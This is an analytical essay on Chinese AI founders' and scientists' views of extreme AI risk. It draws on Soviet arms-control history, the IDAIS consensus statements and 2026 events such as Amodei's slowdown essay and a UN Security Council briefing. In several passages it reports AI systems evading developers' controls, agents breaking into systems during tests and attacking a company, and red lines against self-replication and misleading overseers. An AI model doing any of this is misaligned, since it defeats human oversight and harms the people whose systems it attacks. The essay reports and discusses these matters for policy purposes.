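Velikhov did need permission. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that the NRDC and the Academy jointly run seismic stations around the Soviet test site and the American one in Nevada. Velikhov spent a weekend consulting colleagues and seeking the government's approval before he signed. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) dates the agreement to 28 May, provides for three stations around each site, and puts the group's first-year costs at $2.4 million.

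On 9 July, the day the American seismologists reached Kazakhstan, the Communist Party leadership adopted the CPSU Central Committee's resolution *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986). It declared the government's support for the agreement, put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side, and required foreign specialists to come through the Academy. It also required the party's propaganda department to arrange a newspaper interview with Velikhov and a television report from one of the stations. Hoffman (2010) writes in *The Glasnost tours* that the military strongly opposed the project, and that to satisfy it Velikhov and Cochran agreed to turn the monitors off if the Soviet Union resumed testing.

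Velikhov later told a more dramatic version, according to Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019) in *Citizen Scientist*. He recalled that when hardliners in the Politburo, the party's highest body, opposed the project, Gorbachev suggested dropping it. "Sorry, boss, they're already there," Velikhov answered. This second-hand story fits poorly with the resolution, which refers to a memo that the foreign minister and five others had signed two weeks earlier. Possibly both are true, and the leaders approved on paper something they could no longer easily stop. If so, their permission was weaker evidence than it looked, because refusing would have meant sending the Americans home in front of the world's press.

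But the leadership sometimes said no to Velikhov. In February 1987 he proposed letting Americans visit Sary Shagan, a secret site where the Pentagon said the Soviets had lasers that could attack satellites. According to Hoffman, Central Committee staff warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was, and the committee rejected the idea within five days. Velikhov got the Americans in two years later, and they found obsolete equipment. A listener who knew of such refusals would have had more reason to take the 1986 approval seriously.

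The Natural Resources Defense Council reported that in the summer of 1986 several moderate members of Congress saw the seismometer project as perhaps a sign of a significant change in Soviet attitudes to verification. On 8 August the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, though the measure didn't survive negotiations with the Senate. Those members seem to have been right about verification. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, counts the acceptance of intrusive on-site inspections among the successes or partial successes of the scientists and activists who worked across the two blocs. But it would have been wrong to conclude that the Soviet Union had given up testing. It resumed in February 1987, after an eighteen-month pause that the United States had declined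 to join. Permission to install a seismometer was evidence that Soviet leaders would accept foreign monitoring, but only weak evidence about whether they would keep testing.

Soviet listeners could learn almost nothing about President Reagan's intentions from the same project. The NRDC would have worked for a test ban whatever the White House intended, and the White House intended to keep testing. Some officials quietly helped the group, but the administration also delayed visas for the Soviet seismologists and offered them access to the Nevada sites only if they would watch an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring device. A Soviet official who took the NRDC's enthusiasm as a sign of American restraint would have made the mistake in the top row of the table.

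Before 1985 the Americans could not tell how much Velikhov knew. Von Hippel and Kurokawa record von Hippel's recollection that the Americans hoped the Soviet scientists were influential but didn't know, and that he learned of Velikhov's role as an adviser to Gorbachev only after Gorbachev took power. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev recalls that an earlier leader, Yuri Andropov, had already brought Velikhov into working groups that the Politburo organised. So Velikhov had private knowledge of the leadership's thinking well before his American colleagues had a good way to confirm it.

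### How much influence the Soviet scientists had

Evangelista (1995) concluded in *The paradox of state strength* that supporters of disarmament in several countries had considerable success in influencing Soviet security policy in the 1980s, including on nuclear testing and missile defence. In *Unarmed Forces*, a later book based on Russian archives and interviews, he found that such people at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy. They supplied information and ideas to a closed society and encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones. Many observers consider their influence negligible and credit the Reagan administration with ending the Cold War.

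The monitoring project can't have caused the Soviet moratorium, which began ten months before Velikhov and the NRDC signed an agreement. It may have helped prolong the moratorium, since Gorbachev was under pressure to resume testing by the spring of 1986. The scientists' influence on Soviet policy towards Reagan's planned space-based missile defences is harder to judge. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, told a forum in Moscow that the Soviet Union should agree to missile cuts without first demanding limits on those defences. This contradicted Soviet policy at the time, but it turned out to be a fairly good forecast, since by December Gorbachev had signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. However, von Hippel notes that others had been giving the same advice in private, so the speech may have made little difference.

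Evangelista's explanation is based on how power was organised. Spencer's notes from a conversation with him, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (Spencer, 1994), record his view that until about 1989 civilians had trouble reaching the top leaders, but the state would carry out their ideas if those leaders accepted them. The "paradox" of his 1995 title is that as the party lost its monopoly, scientists could campaign more freely but became less able to get their policies put into practice.

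### What is different about private AI companies

Velikhov had to ask permission from the people whose intentions the Americans wanted to know. The Soviet leadership ran the test site and decided whether foreigners could monitor it and whether the explosions would resume. A Chinese professor may need approval from his university or a ministry to attend a dialogue abroad, but not from Liang Wenfeng. His presence there is at best evidence about the institution that let him go. Velikhov was himself a member of the Central Committee by 1989, according to the biographical note to his article in *Physics Today*. The equivalent in AI would be a scientist who is among the people running the company, as Tang more or less is at Zhipu.

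China also has perhaps nine frontier AI companies, whereas the Soviet Union had one Politburo. Even if a professor won over China's leaders, the companies would still have to carry out the leaders' orders. The 2009 chapter *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* opens with a former Soviet foreign minister's remark that directives work only where shared interests, or obedience and fear, connect people to the centre. Chinese companies have many reasons to obey Beijing, probably more than late Soviet institutions had to obey Moscow.

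Evangelista has asked whether the Soviet experience could apply to China in the field of nuclear weapons. He left open whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access to leaders that Soviet scientists had because of respect for science. He also noted that private contacts between Americans and Soviets were rare, while those between Americans and Chinese are extensive and so not as "special". It is probably also true in AI that the more routine a meeting is, the less anyone can infer from a scientist being able to attend.

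Gorbachev also had an economic reason to want less of the arms race, which was a heavy burden on a Soviet economy that was smaller than America's and in relative decline. AI companies have the opposite incentive, because one that holds back a finished model loses customers to whoever releases one next.

The Soviet scientists could also offer the Americans something to measure. The permanent stations near Semipalatinsk were meant to detect explosions of only a few tons, so a sceptical congressman could look at the seismograms without having to judge Velikhov's character. A model that a company has quietly decided not to release produces no signal that outsiders can measure in this way. A foreign government would need the company to let somebody in to confirm that the model exists and that the company is holding it back.

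## What the international statements say and who signed them

The five IDAIS statements mostly address governments, and their signatories rarely promise to do anything themselves. The statements call for states to register advanced models, test them and sometimes block them, and for developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

### Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai

Nineteen people signed the first statement, after a meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, reproduces the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They asked governments to make registration compulsory for models above a certain capability, monitor large data centres, track AI accidents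 and require independent audits. They also wanted red lines, with anyone running a system that crossed one required to shut it down immediately, along with every copy.

Developers were to give the authorities their risk assessments, show regulators during training and again before release that the model would not cross a red line, and spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. The registration rule would also have covered open-source copies and derivatives. A company that publishes weights would probably find that harder to accept than an audit, since thousands of strangers may hold copies it can't count or switch off.

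IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines that the participants worked out in Beijing that March. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without a person's explicit approval and help. None should unduly increase its own power, give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

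The Beijing signatories wanted governments to start registering large training runs immediately. They proposed making a country's access to world markets depend on whether its AI rules had passed an international audit, which would affect exporters like Alibaba. Developers would have to show, through thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross the red lines. The signatories also repeated the request that a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety.

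The Venice meeting in September 2024 dealt with enforcement, according to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The main proposal in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be getting close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to write a "safety case", a quantitative argument good enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could forbid further training or release until independent experts had approved it.

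The Venice signatories also asked each state to set up an authority that could respond to AI accidents, and states to create an international body to coordinate those authorities. They wanted research into ways for one country to check another's claims. They suggested giving AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public, like the duties of doctors and lawyers. They asked states, philanthropists and corporations to pay for independent research through funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research. This time they named no share of the companies' budgets.

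The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 was mainly about deception. Its signatories stated that some AI systems were already able and inclined to evade their developers' controls. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, pointed out that earlier IDAIS statements had mostly treated such dangers as future ones. The signatories wanted developers to evaluate advanced models rigorously, have people attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. They also called for internationally agreed red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and research into systems that are safe by design.

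### London

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Its participants concentrated on what people might do with AI's help. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the later dangers that today's problems with cyberattacks should warn the world about.

They noted that AI systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and forecast that attackers with very few resources would gain some state-level cyber capabilities within a year. That forecast is unusually easy to check because the year ends in April 2027. They thought some damage was now likely, but urgent action could still prevent harm to society as a whole.

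The first thing they asked of states was to recognise the spread of these capabilities as a common threat and to commit to working against it. They gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordinating this. The statement, which Tsinghua University published in both languages, then sets out more specific requests. Governments should:

- strengthen hospitals, power grids and other critical systems against attack, and pay for long-term repairs such as replacing old software;
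- build their own capacity to test models for both cyberattack and biological capabilities;
- share signs of AI-enabled attacks with each other and with industry;
- make it compulsory to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA;
- give the authorities early access to models that might help someone make a dangerous pathogen, under a tiered system like the one for biological laboratories.

Developers should let vetted defenders use a new model first, to find and repair flaws before attackers can use it. For the models most capable of cyberattacks, developers should verify users' identities and watch for misuse. For biology, they should also train closed models more thoroughly to refuse dangerous requests.

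Most of these measures work only while the company keeps the model on its own servers. An exception is filtering the training data, which the signatories recommended for open-weight models but didn't consider a durable solution on its own. A Chinese company that wanted to follow the London advice and keep publishing weights would therefore have few of these measures available.

The signatories wanted governments and developers to set the thresholds for testing and delayed release in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Of their requests, this would bind companies most tightly. It is only weak evidence that they doubted companies would hold back dangerous models voluntarily, because a law would also protect developers that are willing to wait from rivals that aren't.

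They did make one appeal to the industry's self-interest. The Chernobyl disaster crippled the nuclear industry and still hangs over it, although modern reactors are far safer, and they warned that an AI catastrophe could destroy public trust in the same way. (The two versions of the statement differ here. In English, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is presumably a slip, but anyone quoting the figures should check which version the other side has read.)

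### What the signatories undertook to do

The signatories come closest to a promise in the Beijing statement. They say they will add to the list of red lines at later dialogues, which commits them to meeting again. In the Oxford, Venice and London statements, they make recommendations and call on others to act. Neither IDAIS's nor Concordia AI's account of the Shanghai statement mentions a commitment by the signatories.

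Two people from frontier AI companies signed in Beijing: Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. By signing, they agreed that developers should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhang could have announced that Zhipu would do so. Outsiders could then have asked him every year how much it spent, and a low figure would have embarrassed him. Because he agreed only that developers in general should spend the money, he remained free to wait until the others did.

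His signature is still some evidence of what he believes, because the same text calls for compulsory registration and puts the burden of proof on companies like his. A founder who thought the subject was nonsense would have been less likely to sign it.

### Other open statements

The best-known warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It is a single sentence that puts the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Singer and colleagues note that high-level Chinese figures signed it. MIRI names Zeng Yi as a signatory; he had also signed that year's letter calling for a six-month pause.

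The sentence doesn't ask anyone in particular to do anything. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too, and their companies kept releasing more capable models. So even a chief executive's signature on a general warning is poor evidence that the company will hold anything back.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is much more demanding. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, counts more than 134,000 signatures. The IDAIS signatories have asked for less. In Venice they wanted states eventually to prevent models that could cause a global catastrophe, but they would have let a developer with a convincing safety case continue.

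Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (Zhipu), is an initial signatory of a third appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its *Individual Signatories* list identifies him by that role and omits his Tsinghua post. The signatories urge governments to agree internationally on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They want every provider of advanced AI, which would include Tang's company, to be accountable to the same thresholds. But Tang signed as an individual, so even this signature does not commit the company.

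Yao and Zeng both signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, published about the combination of AI and the life sciences. According to a note under the names, affiliations are listed for identification only and "do not imply institutional endorsement".

### Counting the signatures

The table sorts the Chinese signatories of the first four statements by the posts IDAIS lists for them. "Chinese" here means working for an organisation in mainland China, which excludes a doctoral student in Zurich and two signatories from Singapore. Fu Ying is listed without a post and counts as a former official.

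A signatory with two posts counts under the companies if either post is at a frontier AI company, and otherwise under the state-backed laboratories if either is at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence or Shanghai AI Laboratory. This rule makes the companies' share as large as possible. It puts Tang Jie with the companies and Huang Tiejun with the laboratories, although both are also professors.

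| Statement | University or academy | State-backed laboratory | Former official | Frontier AI company | Other | Chinese total | All signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Beijing 2024 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 13 | 24 |
| Venice 2024 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 31 |
| Shanghai 2025 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 32 |

A couple of entries are debatable. The organisers' website once marked Zhang Ya-Qin as a Venice signatory, but the list for that meeting omits him. Adding him would raise the university count to six. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy, is counted under the laboratories throughout, although Huang had taken over as chairman by March 2024. For London, Tsinghua University's account names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among "numerous other" researchers, which is too little evidence to add a row.

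The "other" column includes Tian Tian, who signed twice and runs RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems. It also includes two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute. One of them, Wei Kai, chairs a working group of the AI Industry Alliance, through which Chinese companies made their own safety pledges.

Twenty-five Chinese people signed the four statements a total of 43 times. Four of those signatures came from people at frontier AI companies: Zhang Peng and Li Hang in Beijing, Tang Jie in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, in Shanghai. Each of them signed only once. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent or Baidu signed any of the statements.

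Those absences don't necessarily mean that anyone refused to sign, because the lists don't show who was invited. American companies are hardly better represented. The only current employee of an American frontier company on the four lists is Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, though Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, also appears as an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI. Bowman is a member of the technical staff, so he is less senior than the four Chinese signatories, who are a chief executive, two founders and a head of research.

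Still, those four names come from only three companies, and two are from Zhipu. A foreign official could reasonably take them as evidence of what some of Zhipu's leaders believe, but they are not evidence about DeepSeek's leaders, no matter how many Tsinghua professors also signed.

### What the executives did when they met the scientists

Company executives have also heard the proposals without signing them. In Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to chief executives including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Lee is not on the list of signatories.

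In July 2025 the Shanghai participants likewise presented their statement to senior officials and to "senior executives from Chinese technology companies", and stressed the need for global coordination on deceptive AI. IDAIS doesn't name the executives or their companies, and neither IDAIS nor Concordia AI, in its newsletter, reports any reply from them. Zhu Yibo is the only person from a Chinese frontier AI company who signed the Shanghai statement, and IDAIS doesn't say whether he was at the meeting with the executives.

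After Beijing the organisers reported the officials' enthusiasm, and they would presumably have been glad to report a chief executive's too. They reported none, which suggests that no executive said anything very encouraging that he was willing to have repeated. However, the executives may have spoken freely because they expected nobody to quote them. If so, the scientists know more about the companies' views than the public does, but a foreign government can't learn those views from the press release.

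Funding is no evidence of the companies' approval either, because the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. This policy protects the forum's independence, but it also means that no company has had to decide whether the meetings were worth paying for.

Not every participant in the 2025 dialogue signed its statement. IDAIS lists Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host the event, among the prominent participants. Two of his research scientists signed the statement, but his name is not on it. He may have had an ordinary reason, such as leaving early.

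### Where the scientists disagree

A joint statement contains what its signatories could all accept, so it tends to hide their differences. Logogram compared the published views of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo (张钹). Zhang helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978 and is now dean of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. All three warn of serious danger, but only Huang appears on the first four IDAIS lists, and he signed only in Beijing.

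Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo disagree about whether anyone should slow down. Huang supported the six-month pause in 2023 and later argued for building stronger defences instead of holding back capabilities, apparently without giving up his earlier view. He has also called for putting as much into dealing with the risks as into development, though he doubted that this would happen. Zhou wants safety and capability to advance together. Taken literally, his 45-degree law means that a laboratory whose safety work has fallen behind must either speed up that work or delay its next model. Zhou seems to prefer speeding up the safety work. He talks of moving from making AI safe to making safe AI, which means including safety in development from the start. Zhang Bo has favoured restricting machines that become more intelligent than people, because he expects people to lose control of them.

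Zhang Bo also doubts that complete control is possible. He thinks a machine needs some freedom and initiative to be intelligent, so nobody can make it obey in everything. This view is hard to reconcile with the Beijing statement, whose signatories hoped that developers might prove mathematically that a system would stay within the red lines. Zhou is more optimistic about engineering and cites his laboratory's SafeWork research as an example of safety by design. But Logogram finds that SafeWork-R1, the main model from that research, doesn't obviously differ in its basic training from other advanced language models.

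They also worry about different things. In 2022 Zhang Bo dismissed the danger that people would use AI to make weapons, and was more concerned about fraud with faked video and audio. He thought people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary. Four years later the London signatories put biological weapons near the top of their list, and he may well have changed his mind since 2022. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which, as Logogram notes, gives him some incentive to emphasise safety. Huang worries about slow harm as well as sudden catastrophe. He has compared the large volume of poor AI-generated text to pollution from chemical fertilisers, which is hard to measure but can do a great deal of damage.

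Because of these differences, whether a company shares "the scientists' view" depends on which statement is meant. A founder who agreed with Huang's more recent remarks could hire more security engineers and publish the next model's weights on schedule. One who agreed with the London signatories would first have to find out whether the model was good enough at hacking to require a delay, and accept a legal obligation to wait if it was.

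## What company founders and engineers say about AI risk

Only four people from Chinese frontier AI companies signed the first four IDAIS statements. Evidence of what the rest think has to come from interviews, speeches and conference panels, which are few and mostly deal with open weights, competition or jobs. It matters which risk each speaker was discussing, because a founder who worries about unemployment may still think loss of control is unrealistic.

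### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng gave two long interviews to the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, in May 2023 and July 2024, before most foreigners had heard of his company, DeepSeek. He discussed original research in China, the shortage of advanced chips, and why a hedge fund would build language models. In the second interview, he also explained why DeepSeek publishes its models. He argued that keeping technology closed gives a company only a temporary advantage, and he described publishing as more a matter of culture than of business.

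The London signatories later wanted to restrict this practice for the most dangerous models. But Liang was defending it as a way to innovate and attract good people, and he wasn't responding to fears that attackers would download the weights. He may have a view on that too. The interview does show that he values publication for its own sake, so he would presumably want a strong reason to delay it.

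Gizmodo's *‘I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively.’* cites a Reuters report that after Liang met Xi Jinping in February 2025, nobody from DeepSeek addressed the public until that November, when Chen Deli, a senior researcher, appeared at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Liang seems to have stayed quiet since. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, wrote in June that he rarely gives interviews.

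Chen told the Wuzhen audience that he was "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its potential effect on society. He expected AI to threaten jobs within a decade as it became good enough to replace people, and he wanted technology companies to act as society's "defender" then.

Someone could agree with everything Chen says and still see no reason to test whether a model can help with pathogens. Chen is also a researcher, and nothing suggests that he decides what DeepSeek releases.

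It is hard to tell how far Chen was speaking for himself. The government organised the conference, and a Gizmodo writer thought his remarks sounded like the party line. The writer still took them a little more seriously than similar talk from Sam Altman, on the grounds that the Chinese state regulates technology companies heavily. That may be a reason to expect the state to act on such worries, but it also gives a researcher at one of those companies more reason to repeat what officials want to hear, which makes the remarks weaker evidence of what Chen believes.

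### Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has talked about the danger more directly than Liang. He ended his talk at the January 2026 summit in Beijing with a question he had put to his own chatbot, Kimi, about whether people should keep developing very advanced AI when it might threaten humanity. He relayed Kimi's answer, which was yes, because stopping would mean giving up on raising the upper limit of human civilisation. The answer added that people should keep the risks under control as they went but not let fear stop them.

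The answer came from a chatbot, but Yang chose to finish with it, so he presumably agrees with it. He accepts that the danger could be real, which is the scientists' starting point, but he rejects stopping. His position is compatible with the London statement, but it doesn't settle whether "keeping the risks under control" could ever mean holding back a finished Kimi model, which is what a foreign government would most want to know.

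At the same summit, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, raised a more specific worry about agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that might act on their own initiative. He said he was less afraid of such a system saying something it shouldn't than of it doing something it shouldn't, such as deciding to throw a bomb into a meeting room. He compared the remedy to raising a child and pointing it in the right direction.

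Lin's distinction matters because of the two meanings of *anquan*. Chinese content rules mostly address chatbots that say things they shouldn't, while an agent that decides to bomb a meeting is a small case of loss of control. Lin ranked the second problem above the first without being asked to sign a statement. But he also described self-directed agents as a promising line of research and didn't propose avoiding them.

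His chief executive has sounded more enthusiastic. At Alibaba's Apsara conference in September 2025, Eddie Wu (吴泳铭) said that AI as capable as people was only a starting point and that the goal was artificial superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass humans. The scientists' Beijing red lines allow self-improvement only with a person's explicit approval. Wu didn't say that anyone would skip that approval, so he didn't contradict them, but he presented self-improvement, which the scientists treated as something to guard against, as a stage for the industry to reach.

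The signatures of Zhipu's Tang Jie and Zhang Peng on international statements remain the clearest evidence that a founder or chief executive at any of these companies takes extreme risk seriously. Yan Junjie of MiniMax has addressed a different concern. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he argued that no single company would monopolise AI. That claim is about market power and doesn't depend on whether anyone can control the models.

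### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the leading AI laboratories must improve their models more slowly. According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed the idea. Within days, outsiders could tell where several American executives stood.

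It would have been useful to do the same for the Chinese founders, but Amodei's essay was awkward for any of them to agree with because it combined several proposals. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", and he wanted the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips and act more strongly against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. He also wanted the United States and other countries to try to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development. A Chinese founder who publicly agreed with Amodei about slowing down would have seemed to endorse cutting off his own company's chips.

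On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of governing AI. According to Global Times, he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. The remarks it quotes are about rivalry between the two countries, not whether laboratories are improving their models too quickly, so they don't show that he rejects any slowdown.

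Beijing was taking some of the same dangers seriously. On the day Guo spoke, Chinese authorities released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of official recommendations. The framework covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks using frontier models, and AI that improves itself, according to the researcher Gabriel Wagner, quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Wagner thought Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. A day later, the foreign ministry said China took both the inherent and secondary risks of AI seriously, according to Zhang's report in *Global Times*.

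Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, thought China's refusal was about more than Amodei's tone. He told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on terms set by American firms. He described AI as a capability tied to sovereignty, which Beijing wouldn't jeopardise after spending years catching up.

State media attacked the proposal itself. In an investigation published on 18 September, Global Times accused the American executives of using safety to protect their lead. One analyst it interviewed said the front-runners wanted to turn a short-term advantage into permanent barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that outside audits and stricter safety tests cost an established company relatively little but might do serious harm to a newcomer. The newspaper also pointed out that Anthropic was still buying computing power and preparing to go public, and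 argued that a company that believed in slowing down would have started doing so.

Liu's argument is serious, and it also applies to the London statement. A legal duty to test models before release would also cost DeepSeek or Moonshot more, relative to its size, than it would cost Google. The argument from Anthropic's behaviour is weaker. Amodei wanted the leading laboratories to slow down together, and someone who sincerely wants that may keep going until the others agree, because stopping alone would just put him behind.

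In press reports, the Chinese side of this argument came from the ministry and from analysts. The press reported no reply to Amodei from Liang, Yang, Tang or Yan, or from Yao, Xue or Zeng. The September coverage therefore doesn't show whether founders and scientists disagreed about his proposal, and only their earlier statements can be compared.

These positions are closer than one might expect, at least on Amodei's proposal. The London signatories had asked only for delays to models above certain thresholds, whereas Amodei wanted slower progress in general, and Zhou Bowen would rather speed up the safety work. The signatories, Zhou and Yang could all have rejected Amodei's plan without contradicting anything they had said. They would probably differ over a narrower proposal, such as a law barring companies from publishing a model's weights until an outsider had tested it.

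If the founders simply think the danger is exaggerated, their apparent silence in this episode is puzzling. Attacking Amodei would have been popular and politically safe, since the foreign ministry and *Global Times* had already criticised him, and a founder could have defended open weights at the same time. Founders who wanted to say that the risk was nonsense had an unusually good opportunity. If they let it pass, they are keeping quiet about any scepticism as well as any worry.

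### The Security Council meeting

Eleven days after Amodei's essay, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI and international security. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. It briefly looked as though DeepSeek would have to address these risks at the meeting.

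*DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report from 22 September, the day before the meeting. Two people familiar with the plans expected DeepSeek to speak. One of them said that Moonshot and other Chinese companies were also invited, that Liang probably wouldn't attend in person, and that the plans might change at the last minute. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot answered Reuters' requests for comment.

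On the same day, a French official gave a different list of speakers. France held the Council's presidency and had called the meeting, so its officials should have known who was coming. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reports that the official named Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for others to download. By the next morning, Reuters had reported the same four names in a story that The Jerusalem Post published as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*.

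Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is likely to have spoken at the meeting. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives from three companies briefed the Council, and names Altman, Amodei and Delangue. The Associated Press's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) names the same three, and Xinhua's Chinese report matches the French official's list. The UN's own record would be stronger evidence, but Xinhua is very unlikely to have left out a Chinese company that had just addressed the Security Council, and Reuters had good reason to follow up its own story.

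Nobody has explained publicly what happened to the invitations. If DeepSeek declined, that would be some evidence that the company didn't want to take a position. If officials in Beijing stopped it from going, that would show what they wanted, but not what Liang wanted. The sources may also have been wrong about how firm the plans were. *Global Times* was still welcoming the companies' participation on the evening of the 23rd in Beijing (that morning in New York). Zhang quoted Chinese experts who called it a sign of Chinese firms' growing role in discussions of AI. That coverage makes it less likely that the government had forbidden the trip well in advance, though the newspaper might not have heard about a late change of mind in time.

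Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said people could lose control of the future to it. Delangue accepted that there were dangers (an AI agent had attacked his company's systems in July), but according to Xinhua he attributed them largely to imbalances between attackers and defenders and between a few companies and everyone else. He warned against frightening stories about AI and wanted more open-source tools. A representative of DeepSeek or Moonshot could have said much the same without offending Beijing or promising to delay anything.

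*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bengio's answer to executives who feel trapped in a race: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He was talking about companies that had said publicly that they wanted to go slower, which the Chinese companies have not done.

### Students and the public

Available surveys suggest that Yao's level of alarm is unusual. If most people who train AI models in China shared it, the founders' silence would matter less, because founders have to hire and keep these people.

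Wang cites a survey by the consultancy KPMG in 47 countries, in which 69 percent of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. The respondents were members of the general public, few of whom develop AI. The question is also a poor measure of extreme risk, since a person could expect large benefits and still think there was a one-in-twenty chance of a catastrophe. Wang warns against taking Chinese acceptance of AI at face value, because the authorities censor some criticism of it.

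Students at Tsinghua and Peking University are closer to the people companies hire. About a thousand of them, surveyed in spring 2024, held views similar to the public's. They were more hopeful about AI's benefits than worried about its harms, and they ranked AI low among possible threats to humanity's existence. A student who ranked AI low may still worry about it and think nuclear war is more likely. But Yao and Xue are deans at one of these universities, and most of the students around them evidently didn't share their view of the danger.

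The survey is also more than two years old, and the answers could well be different now. When it was conducted, DeepSeek hadn't released R1, and AI agents hadn't yet broken into anyone's systems during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Students who go on to work at a frontier AI company may also differ from their classmates, though it isn't obvious in which direction. People who think AI will be extremely powerful are more likely to want to build it, but some of them will also find it more frightening.

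This evidence is a reason not to treat Yao as representative of researchers at DeepSeek or Moonshot, though it doesn't measure how worried they are. A foreign official who knows China's AI community through the dialogues has met people chosen largely because they worry about extreme risk, and should expect the average engineer to worry less.

### Explanations of the silence

The founders might say little because they don't care about extreme risk, fear political trouble, want to keep commercial secrets, or care more about other problems. These explanations imply different things about how a founder would act when he has something to say or decide.

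| Explanation | When the state itself raises extreme risk | In private talks with the scientists | Before releasing a risky model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Repeats the official wording or ignores it | Shows little interest | Runs only the tests the rules require |
| Political caution | Repeats the official wording and adds nothing | Says more than in public | May test thoroughly without announcing it |
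| Commercial secrecy | Speaks freely in general terms | Agrees in general, gives no details of unreleased models | Tests and keeps the results to himself |
| Different priorities | Changes the subject to jobs, open access or competition | Accepts some of the danger, disputes the remedy | Tests for what he thinks matters and publishes the weights |

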